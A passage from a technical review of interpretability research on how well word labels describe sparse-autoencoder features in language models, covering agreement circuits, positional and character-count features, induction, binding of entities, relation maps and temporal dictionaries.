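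Comparing languages gives better evidence against word labels, because a feature that serves the same category in English and Chinese can't depend on a word of either language. Jing and colleagues compared 24 matched categories and found that the two languages shared more features for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax, so the grammatical features are more likely to depend on particular words. The languages also shared more features in the first 16 layers than in the last 16.

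### Changing the text the model writes

*LinguaLens* uses "sufficiency" and "necessity" to describe when a feature is active, while Yao and colleagues use them to describe effects on the model's output. They call a component necessary if the model loses its preference for the right verb when they replace the component's activations with average values. They call it sufficient if giving it the activations from the other sentence of the pair switches the preference.

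Jing and colleagues separately tested how features affect the model's output. They set a feature's value to 10 or 0 while the model generated text, and GPT-4o judged whether the result showed more or less of the property than text generated without the change. They did the same with random features from the same layer.

| Property (layer) | Set to 10: more of it, chosen / random features | Set to 0: less of it, chosen / random features |
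|---|---|---|
| Past tense (8) | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% |
| Linking verb (18) | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% |
| Causality (22) | 32% / 20% | 40% / 36% |
| Simile (26) | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% |
| Politeness (31) | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% |

Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features they tested have clear causal effects. The table supports this for politeness, and for linking verbs when the feature is amplified. The past-tense results differ from the control by only four and two texts, out of 50 per condition, and in a published example, amplifying the past-tense feature also made the writing incoherent. Removing the simile feature had slightly less effect than removing random features.

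Jing and colleagues suggest that several features share each property, so the others compensate when one is removed. But changing up to four simile or politeness features at once had little more effect than changing random features. A label such as "simile" may therefore accurately describe when a feature fires but be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

### Keeping the structure and changing the words

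In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) showed how to remove the influence of particular words. They started from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and had BERT replace the content words one by one while most function words stayed the same. One variant of "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" was "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created".

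They then trained a linear map $f$ on vectors from ELMo, and separately on vectors from BERT, so that pairs of words in matching positions would have similar differences. For "Maple syrup is delicious" and "Neural networks are interesting", the aim is

$$f(v_{\text{maple}}) - f(v_{\text{delicious}}) \approx f(v_{\text{neural}}) - f(v_{\text{interesting}})$$

Training also pushed each pair away from the most similar pair in a sentence with a different origin, which made the map less likely to rely on shared words. Unlike structural probes, the map needed no parse trees for training.

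Ravfogel and colleagues tested the map by finding each word's nearest neighbour among words from other sentences. The neighbour was the same word 73.6% of the time with the original ELMo vectors and 28.4% with the mapped vectors. The share of neighbours with the same grammatical function, such as subject or object, rose from 58.0% to 69.9%. A map trained on an ELMo with random weights reached only 46.1%, so the gain depended on what ELMo had learned. BERT may sometimes have changed the sentence structure along with the words, which would add noise to the training data.

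The experiment used whole vectors, but the same sentences could test a single feature. If a feature stays active at the same position in all the variants, its label can't be a content word. It could still be a function word, since most function words are the same in every variant. To test a supposed relative-clause feature, the researcher would also need relative clauses without "that" or "who", such as "the man I saw".

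### Agreement across a relative clause

Subject-verb agreement is the syntactic task for which researchers have traced features in most detail. Marks and colleagues used pairs such as "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with the first noun. Let $m$ be the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. The effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when the feature takes its value from the other sentence. Testing every feature this way would be slow, so they estimated the effect from a gradient:

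$$\widehat{IE} = \nabla_a m \,\cdot\, (a_{\text{other}} - a)$$

They kept the features with the largest estimates, together with some of the reconstruction errors that the SAEs leave, and called the result a circuit. To see how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, they set everything outside it to average values and computed its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

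Here $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything averaged.

Marks and colleagues labelled each feature by what activates it or by what it causes. In the circuit for sentences with a relative clause, these labels described two routes from subject to verb. In the first, features that detect the subject's number directly promote matching verb forms. In the second, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move information about the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase. The circuit for phrases like "the secretaries near the cars" overlapped heavily with the relative-clause circuit.

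The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled for the relative clause had 86 components and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the labels cover about a fifth of the model's preference. Across four types of agreement sentence, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the behaviour. Removing a few features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, whereas removing neurons took hundreds to have the same effect. They measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards because earlier components mostly handle specific tokens and might not carry over to new nouns. This fits the view that word labels work best in the first layers.

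*RelP* (2025) repeated the analysis with the same dictionaries but estimated effects differently. Gradient estimates can miss features. In one search by Solinsky and Pakhomov, a gradient method found only one of three plural-noun features with strong effects, and it also missed important features in larger models.

### What the feature on "cabinet" stands for

Solinsky and Pakhomov's results for Pythia-70m suggest how the model processes "The keys to the cabinet", which has the same structure as one set of their prompts. A "plural noun" feature is active on "keys" and weakens a feature on "to". The feature on "to" is stronger after a singular subject and inhibits an agreement feature on "cabinet". With less inhibition, the agreement feature becomes active and promotes "are". A label naming one word or category can describe the feature on "keys". It can't describe the features on "to" and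 "cabinet", because their activations change when "keys" is changed to "key", even though their own tokens stay the same.

In long relative clauses with a plural subject, the agreement feature was active on every token of the clause, not just the last word before the verb. "The pending subject is plural" therefore describes it better than any label that mentions a position. This label also explains a mistake. In "The boys that the mother", the feature is mildly active because "boys" still needs a verb, even though the next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature, the model's preference for a singular verb increased. If the label is right, the feature should also become inactive once the main verb "are" has appeared, but their prompts end before that verb and so can't test this.

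Their extension to larger models covers only the first step. They trained dictionaries on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured how far a feature moves the choice of verb. If $B$ is the preference for singular verbs over 367 verb pairs, the strength of a feature in a plural sentence is

$$\frac{B_{\text{swapped}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

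where "swapped" means that the feature takes its value from the singular sentence. One plural feature dominated in each model. Across a prepositional phrase, swapping it moved the preference 47% of the way to singular in Gemma and 33% in Llama. But an embedding depends only on its token, so this is evidence for "plural noun" features, not for features that track a pending subject.

Better evidence for the later steps comes from Pythia-1b, although it concerns neurons and an attention head rather than SAE features. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one head carry most of the agreement signal, and that this circuit also works for relative clauses and Wikipedia sentences. They add that Marks and colleagues published an agreement circuit for Gemma-2-2B with fewer than 250 components.

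These cases suggest that an annotation category is usually a good label when editing the token itself switches a feature on or off and editing the other words does not. "Plural noun" works for this reason, though some plural-noun features cover only people or objects. Categories also suit features that promote a class of words. One output feature in Pythia-70m promotes "are" and "have" along with French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno", and "plural verb form" covers them all. A feature for the start of a relative clause needs a short description that mentions the preceding noun. If editing a distant word switches a feature on or off while the feature's own token stays the same, the label has to state the role of that word.

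### Categories that nobody chose in advance

A researcher who builds pairs for 145 categories can find features only for those categories. Ranking features by how well they match a category always produces a best match, just as every direction has a nearest word. A useful control would be to build pairs for an arbitrary category, such as sentences whose third word begins with "s", and see how high its best features score.

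*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows that the features in an SAE's dictionary need not correspond to the researcher's concepts. It compares features with concepts that combine a word and a position, such as "actor" as the subject. Ordinary SAEs matched these concepts less well than SAEs trained to match them, as one would expect.

But results from pairs can also contradict the researcher's expectations. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find matching features for singular and plural, but found almost only plural ones. They also expected the query and key vectors of an attention head to share a feature that marks the subject. They removed each of 1,024 features from the relevant query vector in turn, and 11.0% of the removals weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half. Removing random directions did so 11.6% of the time, so the test gave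 no evidence of a subject feature in the dictionary.

Other methods don't need predefined categories. Marks and colleagues used clustering to find thousands of behaviours automatically, then traced a circuit for each. Ravfogel and colleagues' map was learned without grammatical function labels, yet it grouped adjectives by whether they belonged to a subject, an object or a prepositional phrase. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the interpretations of English features shift from punctuation, function words and word parts in layers 0 and 2, to phrases and clauses in layers 4 and 8, and to lists, style and dialogue in layer 15. *LinguaLens* found a broadly similar order with its pairs, from word forms and basic syntax in the first layers to discourse in the middle ones.

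Unsupervised methods can propose features, but someone still has to label them. Researchers recognised the role of the agreement feature because they had sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They may never think to build the pairs that would reveal the role of a less familiar feature unless they run a search that starts from the model's behaviour.

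## Features for position, repetition and relations between words

Word labels are least useful for features that stay active however the words change. A feature for the 40th position in a text would activate whether the token there was "cabinet" or a comma, and a feature for repetition would activate on any repeated word. Relations are even harder to label, because a relation such as who bit whom depends on at least two words and may not correspond to any single feature.

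### Neurons and features for position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that respond to a token's position. They studied the OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. For each of $T = 2{,}048$ positions $p$, they measured how often a neuron was active, $r_p$, and compared this with its overall rate $r$:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p \ln\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\ln\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

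A neuron that fires on 10% of tokens at every position scores 0, while one that fires on every token in the first half of a text and none in the second scores ln 2, about 0.69. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05 on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. The clearest cases fired at the same positions in all three kinds of text.

Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest model each respond to certain ranges of positions, and together they cover the whole text. The vectors they add to the residual stream don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words, so a label based on the words they promote would be useless. The larger models' position neurons are less precise and follow broader patterns, such as firing only after a certain point in the text.

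Dictionary features show the same pattern. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, a 2024 research note by Chughtai and Lau, examines an SAE for GPT-2-small's input vectors, each the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. About 50 of its 24,576 features respond to position. The first few positions have their own features, and later features each cover a range of positions. Neighbouring positions have very similar embeddings, and the sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from learning nearly identical features.

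Position can also make an accurate word label fail. The SAE was trained on texts only 128 tokens long, and beyond that length a feature for arrows such as "->" also fires on the token "leep". The problem may be limited to models that learn a separate embedding for each position, since SAEs for Pythia, which encodes position differently, don't seem to have it.

Some positional features also appear in the middle layers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a group of features in layer 6 of GPT-2-small, many of which fire only late in a text. The group includes 91 features from an ordinary SAE but only 18 from one trained to preserve the model's output. This could mean that many positional features matter little to the output, although the second SAE may have others outside this group.

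### Counting characters in a line

Position can also be measured in characters, which a model never receives directly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens so far, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. In one prompt, the model breaks the line because the next word, "aluminum", is too long, while in a matching prompt the next word, "tin", fits.

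In the first layers, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features whose activity rises and falls smoothly with the number of characters since the last line break. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the count increases. They then averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. Each of the ten features covers one stretch of this curve, and adding two or three neighbouring features closely reproduces the points in between.

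In a simplified example with invented activations, feature A rises steadily from 0 at 35 characters to 1 at 45, then falls to 0 at 55. Feature B does the same ten characters later.

| Characters so far | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 52 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The label "35 to 55 characters into the line" is correct for A, but like the other features' labels, it gives only a range. Even A's exact activation can leave two possible counts, since it is 0.5 at both 40 and 50 characters. Finding the count therefore also requires the activations of neighbouring features such as B. Features that track other quantities can have similar labels. In a model trained on strings of brackets, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found a feature that fires when more than 11 brackets are open.

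A linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in Haiku's character count, which might suggest that a single direction encodes it. But Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would serve the model badly. To keep 150 counts distinguishable, it would need either very long vectors or very small gaps. A curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. Suppose, for simplicity, that the curve is a circle, with count $c$ at angle $\theta c$ and line width $k$ at angle $\theta k$. An attention head that rotates the count by $\theta\delta$ then produces the score

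$$\cos\big(\theta(k - c - \delta)\big)$$

This is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. Haiku has several heads that work roughly this way, each with a different $\delta$.

The curve also affects the model's output. When the researchers replaced the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count, in only the six dimensions, the model's line-break predictions changed. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

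Gurnee and colleagues could not label these features just by reading the passages that activated them. They saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, and could tell them apart only on synthetic text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Some later features also need a whole clause as a label, such as one that fires when the next word would overrun the line.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a language model's character-count vectors. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix's dimensions had little effect on line breaks in the shorter range.

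Researchers could fit these curves because they already knew which quantity to look for. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) searched for curved clusters of vectors without choosing a quantity in advance. Across their models, a median of 45% of tokens fell into a cluster. A language model then labelled the clusters as syntactic, semantic or mixed, but these labels are too coarse to show whether any cluster forms a scale.

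### The first token and massive activations

Many transformers produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, at certain positions, often the first. These values can be almost independent of the input, and they cause later tokens to attend to those positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can make 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer lie along one direction.

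An SAE can rebuild such a direction in many ways. In two dimensions, suppose the direction is (1, 0). One dictionary might use a single feature with that direction. Another might use features at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 5/6. Their second coordinates cancel, so the sum is (1, 0). Removing either feature leaves about (0.5, ±0.67), which is wrong in both coordinates, so each feature looks important even though the choice of features was arbitrary.

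Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Gerasimov and colleagues had found that unstable features generally matter less than stable ones. Delisle and Tan also found a weak link between importance and stability across the whole dictionary, so the top-ranked features are an exception to the general pattern.

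In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The features that together rebuild this direction fire almost only at the first position, so the label "first token" would be accurate for all of them but would not distinguish them from each other. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without the first position, so that label would not explain its features.

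The instability comes partly from the training method. With an added penalty on activation size, 94.9% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred in another dictionary, compared with 6.4% without it. It is therefore worth checking whether a feature ranked as very important reappears with another seed before interpreting it.

### Induction features

If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", a model can predict "board" by looking up what followed the earlier "black". This copying is called induction. Yun and colleagues' BERT feature for repeated phrases was an early sign that a feature could track repetition. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found more specific features by training SAEs on the outputs of attention layers.

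One feature in a two-layer model fires on a token if "board" followed an earlier occurrence of that token. To test this, Kissane and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Topic and grammar could not explain the feature's activity, because random text has neither. The feature fired only where "board" came next in the second copy, which rules out a general response to repeated text.

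They also tested whether the feature simply predicts "board". In a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", the model confidently predicted "board" but the feature stayed inactive. When they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence, the feature fired. The label "board", which a vocabulary readout would give, therefore describes the feature's effect but not what activates it. No input word would work as a label either, because any token can activate the feature if "board" followed it earlier. The description "'board' followed this token earlier" is accurate but slightly too broad. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 places that fit it but did not activate the feature, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another word.

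The model has hundreds of such features. Kissane and colleagues selected 586 candidates whose directions came mainly from one induction head. For each candidate, they took the token it most promoted and checked whether the feature fired where that token was due to repeat. A feature passed if it fired in more than 60% of these places, and 450 candidates did, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little connection to the head. The candidates made up about 5% of the features that ever fired. A larger model with one such feature for every vocabulary item would need a very large dictionary just for induction.

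Induction heads can also differ in how much repeated text they require. One of GPT-2-small's two induction heads in layer 5 mostly copies the next token only after at least two matching tokens. Replacing one of the matching tokens in natural text reduced this head's average attention to the token to be copied from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still averaged 0.43. A label such as "repeated text" would not capture this difference.

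Some apparent position features turned out to depend on a word. When a sentence introduces "John and Mary" and then has John give a bottle of milk to someone, GPT-2-small predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that the second "John" carries a signal about the position of the first. Kissane and colleagues removed SAE features one at a time and found three that mattered, all of which seemed to track whether the repeated name had come before or after "and".

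To check this, they replaced the attention outputs at the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. The model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name when those sentences had different names and extra text that changed all the positions, as long as the name's place relative to "and" stayed the same. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The label "second name in the sentence" would therefore have been plausible but wrong.

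### Why a list of features can leave out a relation

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, argue that finding a network's features is not enough without knowing how the network combines them. Their argument has five steps:

1. A network represents its input, at least approximately, as a sum of feature vectors.
2. A sum is the same in any order, so it shows which features are present but not how they are related.
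3. Models can distinguish inputs that contain the same things in different relations.
4. They must therefore do more than add one fixed vector for each thing.
5. A method that only lists features may miss the relation, or find several vectors that seem to represent the same concept.

Suppose one vector has to represent a whole sentence, with "dog" at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), "man" at (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and "bites" at (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then contain the same three features and have the same sum, (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Adding a vector $a$ for the biter and $b$ for the bitten doesn't help, because

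$$(\text{dog} + a) + (\text{man} + b) = (\text{man} + a) + (\text{dog} + b)$$

A matrix can separate the two sentences. Let $B$ move the first two coordinates into the third and fourth places, and apply it to whoever is bitten:

$$\text{dog} + \text{bites} + B\,\text{man} = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1)$$

$$\text{man} + \text{bites} + B\,\text{dog} = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1)$$

An SAE trained on many such vectors could learn one feature for "dog" as the biter and another for "dog" as the one bitten. If a labelling method then called both features "dog", the two sentences would again have identical lists of labels, even though the SAE had separate features for the two roles.

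One reply is that a transformer doesn't have to fit a sentence into one vector. Each token has its own vector, and attention can add "comes after 'bites'" to the one at "dog". The original argument is strongest for positions that have to hold several pieces of information at once, such as the last token before an answer.

Another reply is that a dictionary can give each combination its own feature, as it does for induction. This can take many features, since 10,000 concepts in ten roles would need 100,000. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a third possibility in their line-break study, where features and the connections between them can describe the computation fully, apart from reconstruction error, but in a needlessly complicated way. On this view, the relation can be recovered, but not from the labels alone.

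### Binding names to attributes

Adding a tag does work when the words are at separate positions. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts which state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model has to connect "Bob" with "Thailand". They propose that it adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the two words. For a person $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$, the vectors are

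$$f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The part $f$ identifies the person or country, and $b$ is a tag that identifies the pair. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the country vectors over many texts and subtracted the average for the first pair from the average for the second. This leaves the difference between the two tags, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. By adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's, they could swap the tags without changing the countries. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the original answer.

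| Question about | No change | Countries' tags swapped | People's tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, accuracy was 0.88 using tags from the same task and 0.71 using tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with about 0.3 using random vectors. Tags from a task with longer attributes reached only 0.47. At least one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

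If a dictionary learned these tags as features, "person in the first pair" and "country in the first pair" would be accurate labels. But a reader couldn't tell from either label that Alice goes with France. They would have to find the matching features at the two positions and then look at the words there.

Later work found that such ordering information is reliable only in short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on longer ones. One example pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. They replaced the vector at the end of the question with one from another text, in which Ann was second in the list and loved pie, and the question was about her. The model's new answer shows what the vector encoded:

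| New answer | What the transferred vector encoded |
|---|---|
| Jam | The second pair in the list |
| Ale | Whatever goes with Ann |
| Pie | A pointer to "pie" itself |

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2b relied on position for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of its answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. A model that combined all three had 95% agreement with the language model's predictions. These experiments replaced whole vectors, so they don't show that each mechanism has its own feature. If each does, a word label would suit the pointer to "pie" and perhaps the link to "Ann", but not the place in the list.

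### Relations as linear maps

Binding concerns facts stated in the text. For facts learned in training, the relation may lie in how the model reads a word's vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation could replace this process. For the relation "plays the instrument", the map should turn the vector $s$ for "Miles Davis" into one that predicts "trumpet":

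$$\hat{o} = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

They computed $W_r$ by averaging the derivative of the model's final vector with respect to $s$ over eight examples, and used $\beta$ to correct its size. In GPT-J, they tested 47 relations on facts that the model already predicted correctly. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the model more than 60% of the time. The map fitted others poorly, such as a company's chief executive, even though the model predicted the answers correctly.

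*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found linear structure where Hernandez and colleagues had reported none. Its maps were trained on more examples and predict the answer's output embedding directly. At the best layer, they averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films, on a score that is 1 when the right word always ranks first. But a trained map, like any probe, may find information that the model doesn't use.

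The maps may also be less specific than their names. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps gave the right answer more than 70% of the time on a relation they were not made for. For example, the maps from a capital city to its country and from a food to its country both seem to extract a general property, "country of X". The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

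If Christ and colleagues are right, word labels may describe these features better than the name "relation" suggests. A feature for "associated with France" could support both the capital relation and the food relation. "France" would be a reasonable label for it, though the label would not indicate which relation connects the subject to France.

### Attempts to label the relation

A more direct approach is to label pairs of features. Liu and Deng's scores for pairs of features, $q_i \cdot k_j$, came from the weights alone. On a particular text, weighting each pair by its features' activations and adding up the pairs gives approximately the head's attention score between positions $t$ and $s$:

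$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\; q_i \cdot k_j$$

Each term in the attention score is the contribution of one pair of query and key features, so a researcher can look for the largest. Anthropic researchers introduced a method of this kind in 2025, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to find the attention heads that detect the end of a line. The top query feature was "the current character count is 35–50", and the top key feature was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". Together, these labels suggest that the current line is approaching the length of the previous one, a comparison that neither label describes alone.

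The number of pairs grows quickly. With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 terms. Anthropic researchers also reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025 that several heads can share one attention task, so the pairs for one head may give only part of the explanation. They described the core remaining problem as understanding why models attend where they do.

Probe prompting still uses short labels but chooses them by comparing feature activity across several prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026) applied it to Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, using features from a dictionary that approximates the model's MLPs. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five related prompts. Fixed rules then group and name the features according to where they fire.

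A feature that fires consistently on "Texas" is named "Texas". If a feature in the later half of the network fires on function words, the method looks for a content word within seven tokens and names the feature after that. For example, one feature fired on "is" in the original prompt and on "is", "the" and "as" in the other prompts. Because these words came just before "capital", the feature was named "Say (capital)", which is more informative than "is" and describes the feature's apparent effect.

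To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features named after one set of facts and amplified those named after another, for example to change the answer from one state's capital to another's. They compared the results with those from random features in the same layers, and chose the best settings for each pair in both cases.

| Facts | Answer changed as intended, named features | Random features |
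|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The names therefore identify features that help determine the answer, though much less reliably for paintings. The test is weaker evidence about individual labels because it changes whole groups of features and mainly targets the entities and answers. The agreement feature in Pythia-70m could still get a misleading name, since it fires on content words such as "cabinet". Features that fire diffusely across a prompt are named after the content word on which they are most active, as in "(containing) related". That name suggests containment but doesn't show whether Texas contains Dallas or the reverse.

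## Dictionaries trained on longer spans of text

Every dictionary described so far learned from the vectors of single tokens. That may be one reason so many features track a single word. Several research groups have since trained dictionaries on longer stretches of text. These features capture what a passage is about better than ordinary SAE features do. It is less clear whether they capture how the words in a passage relate to each other, because few of the tests measure that.

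### The assumption that tokens are independent

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that ordinary SAE training treats tokens as unrelated. The loss is a sum with one term per token, and such a loss can be read as the negative logarithm of a probability. If $z_t$ is the sparse code at token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty, the probability that training implicitly assigns to a sequence of codes, before taking the model's vectors into account, is

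$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Because the terms are separate, a feature's activity on one token does not affect its expected activity on the next. But in real text, a passage about furniture usually stays on that topic for a while. Lubana and colleagues found that the vectors of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector.

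An ordinary SAE can learn features that depend on context, as the agreement feature in Pythia-70m shows, but its training doesn't reward a feature for staying active through a passage. Tokenized SAEs use a lookup table to reduce the tendency to learn word features, while the methods in this section change what the dictionary is trained to do.

### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the idea that meaning changes slowly over a text and syntax changes quickly. They set aside a fifth of the features as "high-level". These have to rebuild each vector approximately by themselves, and all the features together have to rebuild it more exactly. A contrastive loss then pushes the high-level features to behave alike on neighbouring tokens. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code at a token in passage $i$, and let $s$ be cosine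 similarity. In a batch of $N$ passages, the loss for passage $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

together with a matching term that swaps the roles of the two tokens. Suppose the batch has two passages. If a token's code has a similarity of 0.9 to its neighbour's and 0.1 to the code from the other passage, the loss is 0.37. If both similarities are 1, because the same features fire everywhere, the loss is 0.69. The features therefore have to be steady within a passage and differ between passages.

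Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B and tested them with probes on exam questions. The probes predicted the subject of the question ("semantics"), which question a token came from ("context"), and the token's part of speech ("syntax"). Temporal SAEs did clearly better than two ordinary SAE designs on semantics and context, with little or no loss on syntax.

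The results changed when they varied the training. The table shows the change in each score for Pythia-160m, using probes on five features.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random token up to 24 places back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
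| Replace the contrastive loss with a simple similarity penalty | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The first two changes both improved context and worsened syntax, by about the same amount. This is the most direct evidence that a longer span can make a dictionary lose grammatical information. Comparing immediate neighbours seems to have little effect on syntax, since dropping the contrastive loss raised the syntax score by only 0.01. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in dictionaries for video, where contrastive objectives compete with reconstruction for a limited number of active features.

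However, part of speech is a narrow measure of syntax, because it depends mostly on the word itself. The table doesn't show what happens to features for relations between words, and some of these might benefit from the contrastive loss. For example, the agreement feature in Pythia-70m is active on every token in long relative clauses, so it is steady from one token to the next. Comparing tokens 20 places apart would favour it less, because many clauses are shorter than that.

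The name "high-level" is also only a rough guide to what a feature encodes. In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues report that part-of-speech information is spread equally across the high-level and low-level features.

### Learning how long each feature lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal along a feature's direction lasts after the feature fires. This did not clearly separate the two groups in a Temporal SAE. Their own method lets each feature learn how long to last. Feature $j$ has an activation $a_j$ at each token and a running state $u_j$, which the decoder uses to rebuild the vector. At each token, the state moves part of the way from its previous value towards the current activation:

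$$u_j(t) = u_j(t-1) + (1 - \lambda_j)\,\big[a_j(t) - u_j(t-1)\big]$$

After ten tokens without new activity, only 0.1% of the state remains if $\lambda_j$ is 0.5, and 90% remains if it is 0.99. Most features decayed quickly, and a few decayed very slowly.

Fast features were easier to describe. In Pythia-160m, descriptions of the fastest half scored 0.93, while those of the slowest 1% scored 0.84. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. The slower features also fired unusually often on punctuation and conjunctions, even though the states of the slowest features tracked the academic subject of the text. A probe on those states identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen using the subject labels. A word label such as "comma" could therefore correctly describe where a slow feature fires but leave out the information its state carries forward. The description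 scores used only the activations, so they may be too low for labels that describe the state.

### Averaging over a turn of conversation

A more drastic change is to give the dictionary one vector for a whole span. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the vectors in each turn of a conversation and trained an otherwise ordinary SAE on the averages:

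$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} x_t$$

They compare the average to a low-pass filter, which keeps what many tokens share and removes what varies between them. Suppose a turn has 128 tokens. A topic direction with strength 2 on every token still has strength 2 in the average, but an agreement direction with strength 10 on a single token drops to 10/128, or about 0.08, so a dictionary with few active features will probably not represent it.

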